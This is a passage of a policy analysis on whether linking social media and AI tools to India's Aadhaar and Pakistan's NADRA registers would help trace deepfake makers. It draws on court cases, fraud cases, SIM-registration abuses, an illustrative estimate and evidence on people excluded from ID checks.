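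The platform could use the national register just once, at enrolment, when Aadhaar face authentication with a liveness check would confirm that the person is enrolling their own face. Without this check, a stalker could enrol a woman's photograph and receive an alert whenever she appeared in a video. The check is one-to-one, so the platform would never have to search the register.

The number of comparisons still matters, because the platform would compare every uploaded face with every volunteer's. With 100,000 volunteers, a million new faces a day and a false match rate of one in a million, it would send about 100,000 wrong alerts a day, or one per volunteer. At one in a billion, it would send about 100 a day. A wrong alert wastes a little of the recipient's time, but nobody is accused, so errors are much easier to tolerate than in a police search.

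The match can't show whether a clip is fake, but the person in it will usually know. The main drawbacks are that the platform would hold a database of volunteers' faces and that the system couldn't check clips in encrypted chats. If the platform enrolled people without asking, the system would become a way to name people in every video anyone uploaded.

### The riots of 9 May 2023 in Pakistan

Pakistan has used its national register to identify people in protest footage. On 9 May 2023, paramilitary forces arrested former prime minister Imran Khan, and protests broke out across the country. Some crowds attacked military buildings, and others set fire to the Radio Pakistan building in Peshawar.

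In Punjab, the provincial government submitted data on 166 people to NADRA, which identified 84 of them, according to Dunya News' *Punjab govt identifies 84 miscreants involved in May 9 riots*. The government had 1,173 pictures, and the public had sent in information about 281 people. Officials also used geofencing, or finding the phones that were in a given area at a given time, and promised safeguards against wrongful arrests, according to vLex's *Punjab govt endorses military*. Combining face matching with geofencing is much safer than relying on the face alone, because it reduces the number of people whom a face could wrongly match. It also relies on Pakistan's biometric SIM records to link phones to names.

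Officials later said they had identified 95% of the rioters, according to The Express Tribune's *'95%' May 9 rioters identified*, but that figure does not separate NADRA's matches from arrests, tip-offs and phone data. In August 2024 police were still looking for some of about 4,500 suspects and planned to find them with Face Trace and the Safe City authority's cameras, according to The Express Tribune's *Punjab Police to use AI to track and arrest May 9 fugitives* (2024).

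The Radio Pakistan case involves Sohail Afridi, chief minister of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province and a member of Khan's party. Police sent 16 videos to the Punjab forensic laboratory. In December 2025 the laboratory compared them with profile photographs and concluded that Afridi was in the footage, according to The News' *KP CM, other PTI leaders present at May 9 riot scenes*. The Standard's *Punjab Forensic Lab 'Confirms' KP C.M.'s Presence in May 9 Riots* reported that the laboratory found splicing in two videos featuring Afridi and another party leader, but based its conclusion on unedited footage. The anti-terrorism court hearing the case also considered NADRA's verification essential, The Express Tribune reported.

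Ali's *Khan-led party's provincial chief minister 'identified' in 2023 Pakistan riots video* reported in early 2026 that NADRA had confirmed Afridi's identity. Samaa TV's *Nadra's report identifies suspects in Radio Pakistan vandalism case* describes the same findings more cautiously. NADRA had received five folders that already contained the suspects' names and profile pictures. Its software "possibly matched" the faces with ID card numbers, and the agency wrote in its report that "ground realities must be verified".

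NADRA was therefore checking names it had been given, not searching for an unknown face. This made a chance match with a stranger much less likely, but it also made the check less independent of what the police already believed. It is unclear from Samaa TV's account whether the software compared the register with frames from the videos or only with the profile pictures. If it used only the profile pictures, the match showed that a well-known politician had a particular ID number, not who was at the riot. The court returned the report and told the investigating officer to resubmit it with the formal charges.

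### India's ban on sharing core biometrics

Indian law is much stricter. Section 29 of the Aadhaar Act (2016) forbids sharing core biometric information "with anyone for any reason whatsoever" or using it for anything except generating Aadhaar numbers and authentication. On its face, this rules out a police search by fingerprint or iris.

The law is less clear on faces. The Act's definitions, reproduced by the law database Indian Kanoon, include the photograph in "biometric information" but limit "core biometric information" to fingerprints, iris scans and any other attributes that regulations add. UIDAI's *The Aadhaar Sharing of information regulation 2016* (2016) therefore allows UIDAI to share a photograph in some circumstances. Faces matter most for photographs and video, but they have weaker protection than fingerprints and irises, which rarely appear in them.

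UIDAI has nevertheless resisted face searches. After someone robbed and killed a Delhi jeweller in 2018, police found no match for the crime-scene fingerprints in their own database. CCTV photographs had no match in a facial recognition database either, so investigators turned to UIDAI, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar officials say no to request for biometrics in Delhi murder investigation*. UIDAI told the Delhi High Court that searching its records for "chance fingerprints and photographs" without an Aadhaar number was outside its mandate and "technologically unfeasible", NDTV reported. It accepted that it could disclose a photograph under the Act's court procedure, but said it could not find an unknown suspect's photograph, according to Oneindia's *Can't use Aadhaar for forensic matches*.

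The technical argument is only partly convincing. UIDAI's point that it didn't collect its data to forensic standards is stronger than the claim that Aadhaar works only one-to-one. UIDAI already runs one-to-many searches to catch duplicates at enrolment, but an applicant gives ten clean fingerprints, while a crime scene may yield a smudged part of one. For faces, the law is the more important barrier, since commercial software can already search millions of photographs in seconds.

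Investigators have tried for years to get around this barrier. India's Central Bureau of Investigation once obtained a High Court order for the biometrics of every enrolled resident of Goa, but the Supreme Court sided with UIDAI, according to Index on Censorship. UIDAI stated in its *Press Note on rejecting demand of access to Aadhaar data* (2018) that it had never shared biometric data with a crime investigating agency. It acknowledged one exception in the Act, for national security cases approved by a committee headed by the Cabinet Secretary.

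Two High Courts refused searches in 2025 even though the person to be identified was dead. Tamil Nadu police had checked call records and CCTV and circulated a murder victim's photograph before asking for his fingerprints to be compared with Aadhaar. In *Unknown vs The Deputy Director* (2025), Justice P. Velmurugan of the Madras High Court dismissed the request on the grounds that the Act barred a general comparison and that UIDAI's system couldn't perform one. LiveLaw's *Dead Person's Fingerprint Can't Be Used To Identify Her From Aadhar Database* reported that the Karnataka High Court also refused a search for a woman whose body police had found in a canal, noting that authentication requires a live finger.

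The Kerala High Court broke with this pattern on 14 October 2026, when it directed a comparison of suspects' fingerprints with the Aadhaar database in a double murder case, according to Jennath's *Sreekrishnapuram Double Murder* (2026). The direction is hard to reconcile with the Madras and Karnataka decisions, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the question. If UIDAI carries out the comparison, it will also have more difficulty telling other courts that such searches are impossible.

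Courts are also considering private uses of face recognition. The Delhi High Court observed in November 2026 that profiling customers through AI facial recognition linked to Aadhaar raises serious privacy concerns (Thapliyal, 2026, *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*). Section 29 does not stop police from searching other collections of faces, such as the one Delhi investigators tried before they approached UIDAI.

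## Whether the link would identify the people who make harmful fakes

A face search identifies the person a fake depicts, so investigators have to find its maker through accounts, phone numbers and payments. Police in India and Pakistan already do this. An identity link would improve attribution only if it led police to makers they can't find today, and each innocent person it wrongly identified would reduce that benefit.

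### The Rashmika Mandanna video

Delhi Police solved one of India's best-known deepfake cases with existing records. In October 2023, a video seemed to show the film actor Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift in a revealing outfit. Someone had put her face on a clip that Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media personality, had posted four days earlier. When the fake went viral in November, police opened a case and questioned a 19-year-old from Bihar whose account they believed had uploaded it first, according to South First's *Delhi Police question Bihar youth in Rashmika Mandanna’s deepfake video case*.

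NDTV reported that by 20 December the police had traced four people, three of them with details from Meta, and that all four had uploaded the video but none had made it. Progress was slow partly because suspects had deleted information from their accounts. The News Minute's *Rashmika Mandana's deepfake video* quoted a source who said Meta had answered few of the police's queries.

In January 2024 police arrested a 24-year-old engineering graduate from Andhra Pradesh over a deepfake video of Rashmika Mandanna. They had analysed 500 accounts and questioned several people who shared the video, according to ThePrint's *Andhra engineer held for viral Rashmika Mandanna deepfake*. Police say he made it to attract followers to a Mandanna fan page, which grew from 90,000 to 108,000 followers in two weeks. He had since deleted the post, renamed the page and erased data from his devices, but police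 say he confessed, according to The News Minute's *Andhra techie made Rashmika Mandanna’s deepfake for followers on fan page*.

If Instagram had held a verified name for every account, police could have skipped asking who was behind each one, but they would still have had to work out which account posted the video first. The teenager and the four uploaders would have been easier to name, but none of them had made the video. A user code hidden in the video might have led police to the maker faster if he had used a commercial AI service that added one and the code had survived reposting.

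The case also shows why supporters want tracing to take less work. Few victims are famous enough for police to examine 500 accounts on their behalf. In 2021 an official of Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency (FIA) told a parliamentary committee that its cybercrime wing had received 89,000 complaints and had 162 investigators, according to Dawn's *FIA official’s remarks on Nadra data raises alarm* (2021). That is about 550 complaints per investigator, so a tool that saved a day per case could make a big difference.

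### People the victim knows

An identity link would probably work best against someone like a student's former boyfriend who makes a sexual deepfake of her and posts it from an anonymous account. He is likely to use his own phone and a popular app, and he probably has no stolen identity to use. The student may already suspect him, and then even a badly damaged watermark code could help confirm her suspicion.

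Existing records would often be enough to identify him, though, if he had registered the account with his own phone number or sent the video to classmates on WhatsApp. The link would help most if he had signed up with a throwaway email address or if the platform was slow to answer.

The link might also stop some people from posting harmful fakes at all. A platform that knows their names is more likely to deter people who act on impulse or to gain followers than people who have planned a crime. This deterrent effect could be larger than the gain in tracing, but it is hard to measure because nobody can count the fakes that people decided not to make.

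### Scam groups

On 19 October 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a home ministry body, warned that fraudsters were running Facebook and Instagram advertisements with deepfakes of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the finance minister and state chief ministers. The advertisements promoted fake welfare schemes, and people who responded lost money, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026).

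The closest guide to how scam groups would respond to identity checks on social media is how they respond to them at banks, where they use "mule" accounts that belong to other people. In February 2026, police in East Kutch, Gujarat, said a network had moved more than 1.82 billion rupees through 81 such accounts, according to IANS's *Gujarat*. Dunya News' *NCCIA recovers biometric data of 600,000 citizens during raid* (2026) reported that Pakistan's junior interior minister, Talal Chaudhry, told a committee in September that people were renting out their bank accounts even though they knew they could go to prison if the accounts were used for crime.

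If people will rent out a bank account despite that risk, some would presumably rent out a verified Instagram account too. A trace would then identify the account's owner, who may know who paid them or may have dealt only with a stranger on Telegram.

Police do catch scammers with existing records. Telangana Today described a "digital arrest" case in which criminals posing as anti-terrorism officers took about 15.5 million rupees from a victim. Police in Navi Mumbai analysed the WhatsApp accounts, Signal profiles and phone numbers involved and arrested a man who had 347 SIM card pouches. In July 2026 Delhi Police arrested a loan fraud suspect after tracing the money to a bank account he operated, according to The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026). Neither report mentions a deepfake, but the methods would work equally well on a scam that used one, because the scammer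 still has to collect the money and the payment trail doesn't depend on how the video was made.

### Campaigns and foreign operations

Investigators of a political fake often have no victim's payment to trace. If a party posts a fake from its official account, everybody already knows who published it. A more careful campaign might hire a contractor to make the video and have volunteers post it from pages that appear independent. An identity link would identify the volunteers, but investigators would still need messages, payment records or a witness to show that the party had ordered the fake.

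The link could show a platform that the same person had verified forty supposedly independent pages, a connection that is hard to see now. Platforms can already infer some of these connections from shared devices and internet addresses, but a verified identity would be firmer evidence, unless a campaign had given each page to a different supporter.

Foreign operations are the hardest to identify. Their staff aren't on the Indian or Pakistani register, so a search can't return their names. They can use foreign phone numbers, or identities bought or stolen in the target country. Under India's first-originator rule, the person identified could then be someone in India who merely believed a fake video and forwarded it.

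People inside the country can also make themselves look foreign. In July 2026 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the telecom regulator, warned the public against buying illegally sold foreign SIM cards (Usama, 2026, *PTA warns against use of foreign SIMs*). These SIMs are not linked to a Pakistani identity card.

### Tools outside national rules

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The user doesn't need an account, and nobody assigns them a code. Even if the developer supplies a program that adds a watermark, a user with some technical skill can skip that step. India's 2026 rules bind companies that offer tools as a service, and they don't cover a copy of a model already on someone's laptop.

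Foreign services leave a similar gap. A small company abroad with no staff or revenue in India could ignore the rules, or know its customers only by email address. Indian police would then depend on the company's goodwill or on help from its home government.

User codes would therefore probably identify careless makers much more often than organised ones. Someone planning a large fraud has good reason to look for a tool that adds no code, while a teenager with a phone app may never have heard of codes. The difference would shrink if app developers packaged open-weight models into simple apps, because careless users would then use unmarked tools without trying to avoid the codes.

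Supporters can reply that a fake does little harm until someone posts it, so verified accounts on the major platforms would cover files from any tool. This is a good reply, and the question then becomes whether the person using an account is the person whose identity was verified.

### The Ahmedabad case

An Ahmedabad businessman stopped receiving the one-time passwords for his Aadhaar-enabled payments and at first blamed a technical fault. He then found that someone had changed the mobile number linked to his Aadhaar record and taken out loans in his name. Police arrested four people in April 2026, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026). By 8 May they had arrested three more, and one suspect was still at large.

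Police say a gang used AI-generated video to pass an Aadhaar identity check, replaced victims' linked numbers with one it controlled, and then opened bank accounts and borrowed in the victims' names. The loans were usually between 25,000 and 50,000 rupees, and Lokmat Times' *Social media photos to fake loans* (2026) reports that the scheme brought in only about 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year. The police told the Aadhaar authorities that they had found "serious loopholes". No court has yet tested the police account, but if it is right, a small group with modest income could defeat the check.

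Changing the number linked to an ID record can be as useful to a thief as passing a face check. Police say a network in July's Delhi loan case changed the numbers linked to victims' Aadhaar records and used about 50 people's details to borrow 16 million rupees.

None of the suspects is accused of publishing fake media under a victim's name, but the same access would have allowed it. Whoever controls the linked number receives the one-time passwords that eSign accepts. If the gang had signed a fake video this way, it would have carried a valid certificate in the businessman's name. The response code in the certificate would have led investigators to an application form with his address and photograph, so they could have wrongly accused him even if they had followed every step correctly.

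He would have had some evidence in his defence. The Aadhaar record would show a recent change of number, and the mobile operator might have registered the new SIM to someone else, but investigators would have to look for both. He noticed the theft because he used Aadhaar payments regularly. Someone who rarely used them might not find out until the police arrived.

### UIDAI's response

Before the Ahmedabad arrests, UIDAI had already invited developers to propose tools for detecting deepfakes, masks and other spoofing in Aadhaar face authentication, with applications open until 15 November 2025, according to Digital India. In February 2026 its head of engineering, Barada Prasad Sabut, said that every fingerprint submitted for authentication goes through a liveness check and that AI also looks for fraud in face and iris images. If an attempt looks suspicious, the system can contact the resident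 by voice to check whether it was genuine, Business Today reported.

That month UIDAI also announced better software for finding duplicate enrolments and for checking documents against the issuing agencies' databases. UIDAI's *The Invisible Shield* describes the document checks as a way to stop enrolment fraud "at the source". The two changes should make it harder to enrol twice or with a forged document. They are less relevant to the Ahmedabad case, where the gang allegedly took over victims' genuine records.

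UIDAI lists other safeguards, including liveness detection for faces, deactivating dead people's numbers and letting holders lock their biometrics so that nobody can authenticate with them. In a June 2026 advisory, the home ministry recommended the lock as "the strongest defence" against this kind of remote identity theft. It warned that deepfakes can get past face authentication, liveness checks and the video calls that banks use to verify customers, according to IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026). The ministry also urged banks and financial technology companies to strengthen their checks on new customers immediately, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026).

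The lock protects only people who switch it on before a thief reaches their record, and many holders have probably never heard of it. UIDAI does not appear to have published a response to the Ahmedabad case itself or said whether it closed the loopholes that police reported.

### SIM cards in other people's names

In Pakistan, the weak point in biometric SIM registration is the retail outlet. Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that the PTA, the telecom regulator, had fined mobile operators a total of about 740 million rupees (US$2.7 million) for failures in issuing SIMs. The regulator found that retailers had activated SIMs without the genuine consent of the people whose names were on them, and that operators had supervised the biometric checks poorly. The enforcement records point to misuse of fingerprint devices at the outlets, not a breach of NADRA's central database.

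In one case, the PTA fined the operator Zong 116.7 million rupees after a citizen complained that someone had activated two SIMs on their identity card without their consent or presence. The PTA raided two Lahore outlets in October 2025 and examined their devices. One device had been used to activate an unusually high number of SIMs on women's cards from several districts, and another to activate SIMs far from the area it was meant to serve, according to CW Pakistan's *PTA Fines Zong Rs 116.7 Million Over Illegal SIM Activations* (2026). In a separate case against Jazz, retailers had used women's cards to activate dozens of SIMs between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., CW Pakistan reported.

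Zong said in its defence that it had processed every activation through approved biometric procedures and found no sign of manipulation. The PTA rejected the defence, but if Zong was right about the procedures, that weakens the case for an identity link, because a fraudulent registration that passes the approved check looks the same in the operator's records as an honest one.

The number of affected SIMs is large but uncertain. According to National Assembly of Pakistan's *Standing Committee on Interior and Narcotics Control meets* (2026), the PTA told members in September that it had blocked about 18.2 million SIMs in two and a half years. Pakistan has just over 204 million active SIMs. Dunya News quoted the PTA chairman as saying that the blocked SIMs were fraudulent and in other people's names, but the official record mentions only the blocking. More than 3.2 million of the SIMs blocked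 between July 2024 and June 2025 were in the names of dead people, according to ProPakistani's *PTA Blocked Over 3.2 Million Phone SIMs in a Year* (2026), and relatives may have been using some of those innocently.

When Farhan Chishti, a member of parliament, landed in Islamabad on 12 January 2026, his phone was dead because a shop in Karachi had issued a duplicate SIM for his number that he had never requested. Whoever held the SIM moved 1.5 million rupees out of his bank account, according to Geo News' *Dead phone, drained account* (2026). The money went to several accounts, including one that someone had opened in a woman's name without her knowledge. Investigators who followed either the phone number or the money would have reached an innocent person first.

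The PTA chairman told the September committee about a woman in Rajanpur who gave her thumbprint because someone told her it was needed to receive rations. Someone used it to register a SIM in her name, and that SIM was later used in a terrorist activity. If the SIM had been used to post a deepfake, the records would have identified her as the source.

Pakistani officials have known about this pattern for years. The FIA official who spoke to parliament in 2021 said that when his team traced a suspect in a financial fraud, it usually found an elderly man or woman whose data someone else was using. Yet the PTA warned in December 2025 that any misuse of a SIM is "the sole responsibility of the registered user". Dawn's *Sim owners responsible for illegal use, warns PTA* (2025) noted that in most cases the owners had not been involved. The PTA has since told citizens to avoid legal trouble by checking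 which SIMs are in their name and blocking any that others use (Soomro, *PTA urges citizens to check SIMs registered against their CNICs*, 2026).

Stronger checks have been slow to take effect. In 2021 the PTA said it was introducing fingerprint readers that detect a live finger, but in its 2026 order it found that Zong had not enforced the feature. In September 2026 the regulator began requiring face verification for SIM cards, according to Daily Pakistan's *Facial Verification Now Required for SIM Cards Under PTA's New Fraud Measures* (2026). The parliamentary committee also wants customers to be alerted immediately whenever someone registers a SIM in their name. This might help more than another scan, because the alert would reach the victim even if a shopkeeper was part of the fraud.

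### Leaks and forged cards at NADRA

A joint team of Pakistani investigators found that the personal details of as many as 2.7 million citizens had been compromised at NADRA between 2019 and 2023. According to Dawn (2024), which relied on unnamed sources, the team implicated NADRA offices in Karachi, Multan and Peshawar and cited evidence that the data had surfaced in Argentina and Romania. NADRA's chairman later told a parliamentary committee that the agency had dismissed six officials over the breach, which supports the account. Committee members complained that other key officials had escaped punishment and that some had been promoted, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Six NADRA officials dismissed over data breach affecting 2.7 million citizens*.

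The breach covered just over 1% of the people on the register. The "particulars" Dawn mentioned may not include fingerprints, and a thief who has only a name, an ID number and a date of birth shouldn't be able to pass a biometric check. But many online services accept typed details or a photograph of a card. If a social network verified its users that way, the thief could open an account in a stranger's name and post fakes from it. Police would then find the complete and accurate details of a person who had never seen the account.

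Fingerprint data leaks too. Officials of Pakistan's cybercrime agency told the September committee that they had recovered the biometric data of 600,000 people in a single raid. Because people cannot change their fingerprints as they would a stolen password, those 600,000 may remain exposed for the rest of their lives.

Fake identity cards cause a different problem. NADRA's chairman admitted to a Senate committee that some staff had helped to issue them, and said the agency had suspended 84 officials, according to The Standard's *NADRA Chairman Admits to Staff’s Involvement in Issuing Fake CNICs*. Someone with such a card may pass every fingerprint check, because the register pairs their own fingerprints with a false name. More frequent or more accurate biometric checks wouldn't expose them.

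Leaks can also come from the organisations that use the register. Daily Pakistan's *Soneri Bank Manager lands behind bars for selling Pakistanis’ NADRA Data* (2026) reported that police arrested a bank manager in October 2026 for allegedly selling thousands of NADRA records to fraudsters. Geo News describes another case, in which a bank officer viewed about 30 customers' accounts before money disappeared or restrictions appeared on them. He also offered to pay a NADRA employee for data, but the employee refused. Compulsory identity checks on social media would give more companies and their employees access to this data.

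### Estimating the gain

No published study appears to measure how often an identity link would identify the person who made a fake. The calculation below uses only assumed percentages, to illustrate which assumptions matter most.

Suppose 1,000 harmful fakes appear in a country where AI companies and platforms must link their users to the national register. People acting alone, such as a former boyfriend or a fan-page owner, make 400 of them. Scam groups make 400, political campaigns 100 and foreign operations 100. For each group, the estimate depends on the share of traces that return a name and the share of those names that belong to the maker. Any other name is a "false name", such as that of an identity theft victim, the owner of a rented account or someone who only forwarded the video.

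| Maker | Fakes | Traces that return a name | Names that are right | True name | False name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acting alone | 400 | 70% | 90% | 252 | 28 | 120 |
| Scam group | 400 | 50% | 20% | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Political campaign | 100 | 50% | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Foreign operation | 100 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 55% | 58% | 317 | 233 | 450 |

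The 20% for scam groups is based on the FIA official's remark that the people traced were usually not the culprits. The figure for foreign operations is 0% because their staff aren't on the register.

Police would also find some makers without the link. If existing records returned a name for 50% of the fakes by people acting alone, 30% of those by scam groups, 40% of those by campaigns and 10% of those by foreign operations, and the names were right as often as before, police would get 224 true names and 146 false ones. The link would therefore add 93 true names and 87 false ones. Of these, 72 of the true names would come from fakes by people acting alone, and 64 of the false ones would come from fakes by scam groups.

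| Case | True name | False name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 224 | 146 | 630 |
| With the link | 317 | 233 | 450 |
| With the link, and half of the names in scam cases are right | 377 | 173 | 450 |
| With the link, but a third of traceable people acting alone switch to untraceable tools and accounts | 233 | 224 | 543 |

A supporter would probably dispute the 20%, since a good biometric link should make identities harder to steal. If it raised the figure to 50%, the link would add 153 true names and only 27 false ones. A critic would point out that people change their behaviour. If a third of the people acting alone whom the link could have traced moved to open-weight models and unverified accounts, the gain would fall to nine true names, with 78 extra false ones.

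The estimate leaves out fakes that people never make because they fear being traced, and counting these would favour the link. It also treats each name as the end of an investigation, but police can check a name against other evidence. In the Mandanna case, they eventually moved on from the four uploaders to the man they believe made the video. The harm to an innocent person depends on whether police check the other evidence before they make an arrest or release a name.

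### Where a link would help most

The link would be more useful for verifying accounts and advertisers in advance than for finding unknown makers of fakes. To prevent impersonation, a platform can check that an account called "Ministry of Finance" belongs to the ministry before it posts anything. Platforms could also verify anyone who buys an advertisement that features a minister. That would have made the fake welfare advertisements harder to run, although a scammer could still use someone else's verified account.

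The link could also help platforms keep out repeat offenders. A banned harasser can return within minutes with a new email address, but the platform could recognise him if each account depended on a verified identity. This is part of the reason the Indian parliamentary committee wanted lasting flags on accounts that users repeatedly report. Organised groups could still buy new identities. Police in Faisalabad arrested a suspect with 195 active SIMs, according to Digital Pakistan. But each new identity would take money and effort to get, and an ordinary harasser would be unlikely to have a supply of them.

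Officials could also sign their genuine statements. Suppose the finance ministry had publicly promised to sign every video announcement. When the fake about bank withdrawals appeared on Friday evening, a television newsroom could check it within seconds and see that the ministry hadn't signed it. Unlike most missing records, the missing signature would be evidence of a fake, because the ministry always signs its videos. The check would work even if the forger had used an open-weight model, a stolen SIM or a server abroad.

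To sign its own videos, a ministry needs only a certificate in its name and a reliable way for viewers to check it. Ordinary citizens wouldn't have to connect their videos to Aadhaar or NADRA. One risk is that a minister caught on a genuine hidden-camera recording could point out that the ministry never signed it, and some viewers would believe the recording was fake.

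## People who cannot enrol, authenticate or keep their ID

A ministry can sign every video it publishes, but an ordinary person can use a state-verified identity only if the ID system works for them. Some people have never enrolled, often because they lack the right documents. Others have enrolled but fail the check because decades of farm work have worn down their fingerprints or their record shows an old phone number. Still others could pass, but the authority has suspended their ID.

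If social media platforms accepted only users with a working national ID, these people could post only by borrowing someone else's account. If platforms required the ID only for a badge, they could still post, but viewers might take them less seriously. People who never enrolled would have no badge, people with worn fingerprints might need several attempts to get one, and people whose IDs officials suspended could lose theirs. The best evidence on how often these problems occur comes from food rations, pensions and SIM cards, which already depend on national IDs.

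### Who has no working Aadhaar

*State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019) is the largest survey of Aadhaar users. The consultancy Dalberg conducted the study, and Omidyar Network India funded it. Between May and September 2019, interviewers put a ten-minute questionnaire to 147,868 people across India and a 45-minute one to 19,209 people. The survey found that 95% of adults had an Aadhaar number, but about 102 million people did not, 75 million of them children. The share without a number was 90% among residents of the north-eastern state of Assam, 30% among homeless people and 27% among third-gender people.

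Coverage has grown since then. According to ThePrint's *As UIDAI's budget falls to a fourth of funds sought* (2026), UIDAI estimated in December 2025 that 1.34 billion living people had an Aadhaar number, out of a projected population of 1.435 billion. These estimates differ by about 90 million people, many of whom are probably young children.

An Aadhaar number can also lapse. Children must update their fingerprints and iris scans at ages 5 and 15, and about 170 million updates are overdue. UIDAI plans to clear the backlog over five years. It may deactivate a child's number if the biometrics have not been updated by age seven, according to New Kerala's *Parliament panel reviews UIDAI functioning, to examine Aadhaar issues in detail*. In June 2026 the agency that runs Aadhaar enrolment in Kerala warned that cards could become temporarily invalid if holders missed their updates, the Malayalam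 newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported.

The law makes the holder responsible for keeping the record accurate. Ranganathan notes in *The Economy (and Regulatory Practice) That Biometrics Inspires* that UIDAI can require people to update their biometrics at their own expense. UIDAI has waived the fee for children aged seven to 15 for a year from October 2025. The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's state auditor, thought the charge unfair to adults too. It found that residents had paid for more than 73% of the 30.4 million biometric updates in 2018–19 to correct faulty records, and it did not blame them for poor scans at enrolment.

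Ration shops have fingerprint readers, but someone verifying a social media account at home would probably use a one-time password or a face check, so the phone number on their record may matter more than their fingerprints. In 2019, 39% of Aadhaar holders had no phone number linked to their record, and another 15% reported an error in the number. More people have probably linked a number since then, because many services now ask for one.

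Totapally and colleagues also found that optional checks can become compulsory in practice. India's Supreme Court had ruled that banks and phone companies could not insist on Aadhaar, yet more than half of the people who used it to open a bank account or buy a SIM card said the provider would accept nothing else. Problems with Aadhaar had prevented 3.3% of people from opening a bank account and 0.8% from getting a SIM card. A platform's voluntary badge could also become hard to refuse, for example if the platform showed unverified users' posts to fewer people.

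The survey also contains some good evidence for an identity link. Aadhaar was the first ID of any kind for 8% of people, and 49% had used it to get at least one service for the first time. A farm labourer with no press card or professional profile might find an Aadhaar badge the easiest way to prove who she is online.

### How often the check fails

The newest official failure rate is more than eight years old. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018), between 90.9% and 95.0% of biometric authentications matched the record each year from 2013 to 2017, and 93.5% did in the first three months of 2018. A 2012 pilot had achieved 98% with fingerprints and 99% with irises, so the system performed worse in everyday use than in the trial.

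The ministry argued that a "no" is not a failure, because the system may have caught an impostor or someone may have typed the wrong number. This is partly right, but the rate counts a thief and a widow with worn fingerprints in the same way. Other figures suggest that welfare recipients had more trouble than bank customers. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reports that in 2018 UIDAI's chief executive showed the Supreme Court a slide on which the success rate for government services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, while the rate for private services had improved.

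These rates count failed attempts, so they don't show how many people are locked out. Suppose 6.5% of attempts fail. If failures were random, someone allowed three tries would fail all of them on about one visit in 3,600 (0.065³ ≈ 0.00027). If the same 6.5% of people failed every time, about 87 million Aadhaar holders could never pass a biometric check. The real pattern lies between these extremes, with some people failing repeatedly because age or manual work has permanently damaged their fingerprints.

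Household surveys give a better idea of how many people are excluded. Totapally and colleagues found that 4.7% of ration users had failed a biometric check on their most recent attempt to collect food. About two-thirds of them got their rations anyway, which left 1.5% of all users with nothing. Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar* summarised an earlier survey of three states, which estimated that about two million people went without rations each month because of Aadhaar problems of all kinds. Many more went without for other reasons, such as shops running out of grain.

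A shopkeeper who has served a family for years can give them their rice even when the machine rejects a fingerprint. A platform that verifies users with software has no such personal knowledge of them, so it would need a formal alternative for people who fail the check. Human discretion doesn't always help customers, though. Some dealers in the state of Jharkhand told customers that the check had failed when it had succeeded.

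The government does not appear to know how many people currently fail biometric checks. In August 2025 an MP asked whether it had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits because of these checks. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology cited no survey in its reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), and attributed fingerprint problems to old age, manual labour and locked biometrics. The previous month, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had heard that high failure rates could exclude eligible people from welfare, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*. In July 2026 another committee listed failures among elderly people and manual labourers as a recurring problem in the states it examined, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*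 (2026).

More recent figures mostly reuse the old rate. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* estimates 20.3 million failures a month by applying a 6.5% rate, which matches the official figure from 2018, to 312 million biometric checks. If 6.5% of the biometric checks among Aadhaar's 90 million daily authentications still failed, roughly four million attempts would fail each day, though many people would succeed on the next try.

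### The Jharkhand experiment

The strongest evidence on what happens when an ID check becomes compulsory comes from a randomised experiment in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. It concerned the Public Distribution System, through which about 800 million Indians receive subsidised food from local dealers. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, the economists who ran the experiment, defend their reading of the results against critics.

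The state randomly divided 132 administrative areas, called blocks, into two groups. In 87 blocks, cardholders had to authenticate with Aadhaar before a dealer could serve them. The other 45 did not have this requirement until May 2017. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the requirement.

The study mainly measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to dealers and the grain households received. The requirement did not reduce leakage, but it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. People who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less.

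The fingerprint check failed to reduce leakage because at most 3% of ration cards were fake, and dealers who cheated often gave real customers less than they were due, which a fingerprint check cannot detect. An identity check on social media would have a similar weakness if most harmful posts came from people using their own names.

The second stage went worse. In July 2017 the state began a policy called reconciliation, subtracting from each dealer's deliveries any grain that the digital records showed as undistributed. According to the records, the average dealer in the 87 blocks was by then holding about a month's supply, but many had already disposed of some or all of it and had little to hand out. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries in those blocks, received nothing. Over the policy's four months, households bore 49% of the cut in deliveries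 through smaller rations. The state withdrew the policy after complaints, then reintroduced it in August 2018.

The researchers and their critics interpret this stage differently. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that leakage did fall, so the experience shows a trade-off between corruption and exclusion. They also think the state could have avoided much of the harm by ignoring the dealers' old stocks and starting afresh. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in an article also titled *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, reply that the reconciliation result comes from a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. They think the state briefly recovered grain that dealers had already stolen. Neither side disputes the randomised result, which bears most directly on compulsory ID checks.

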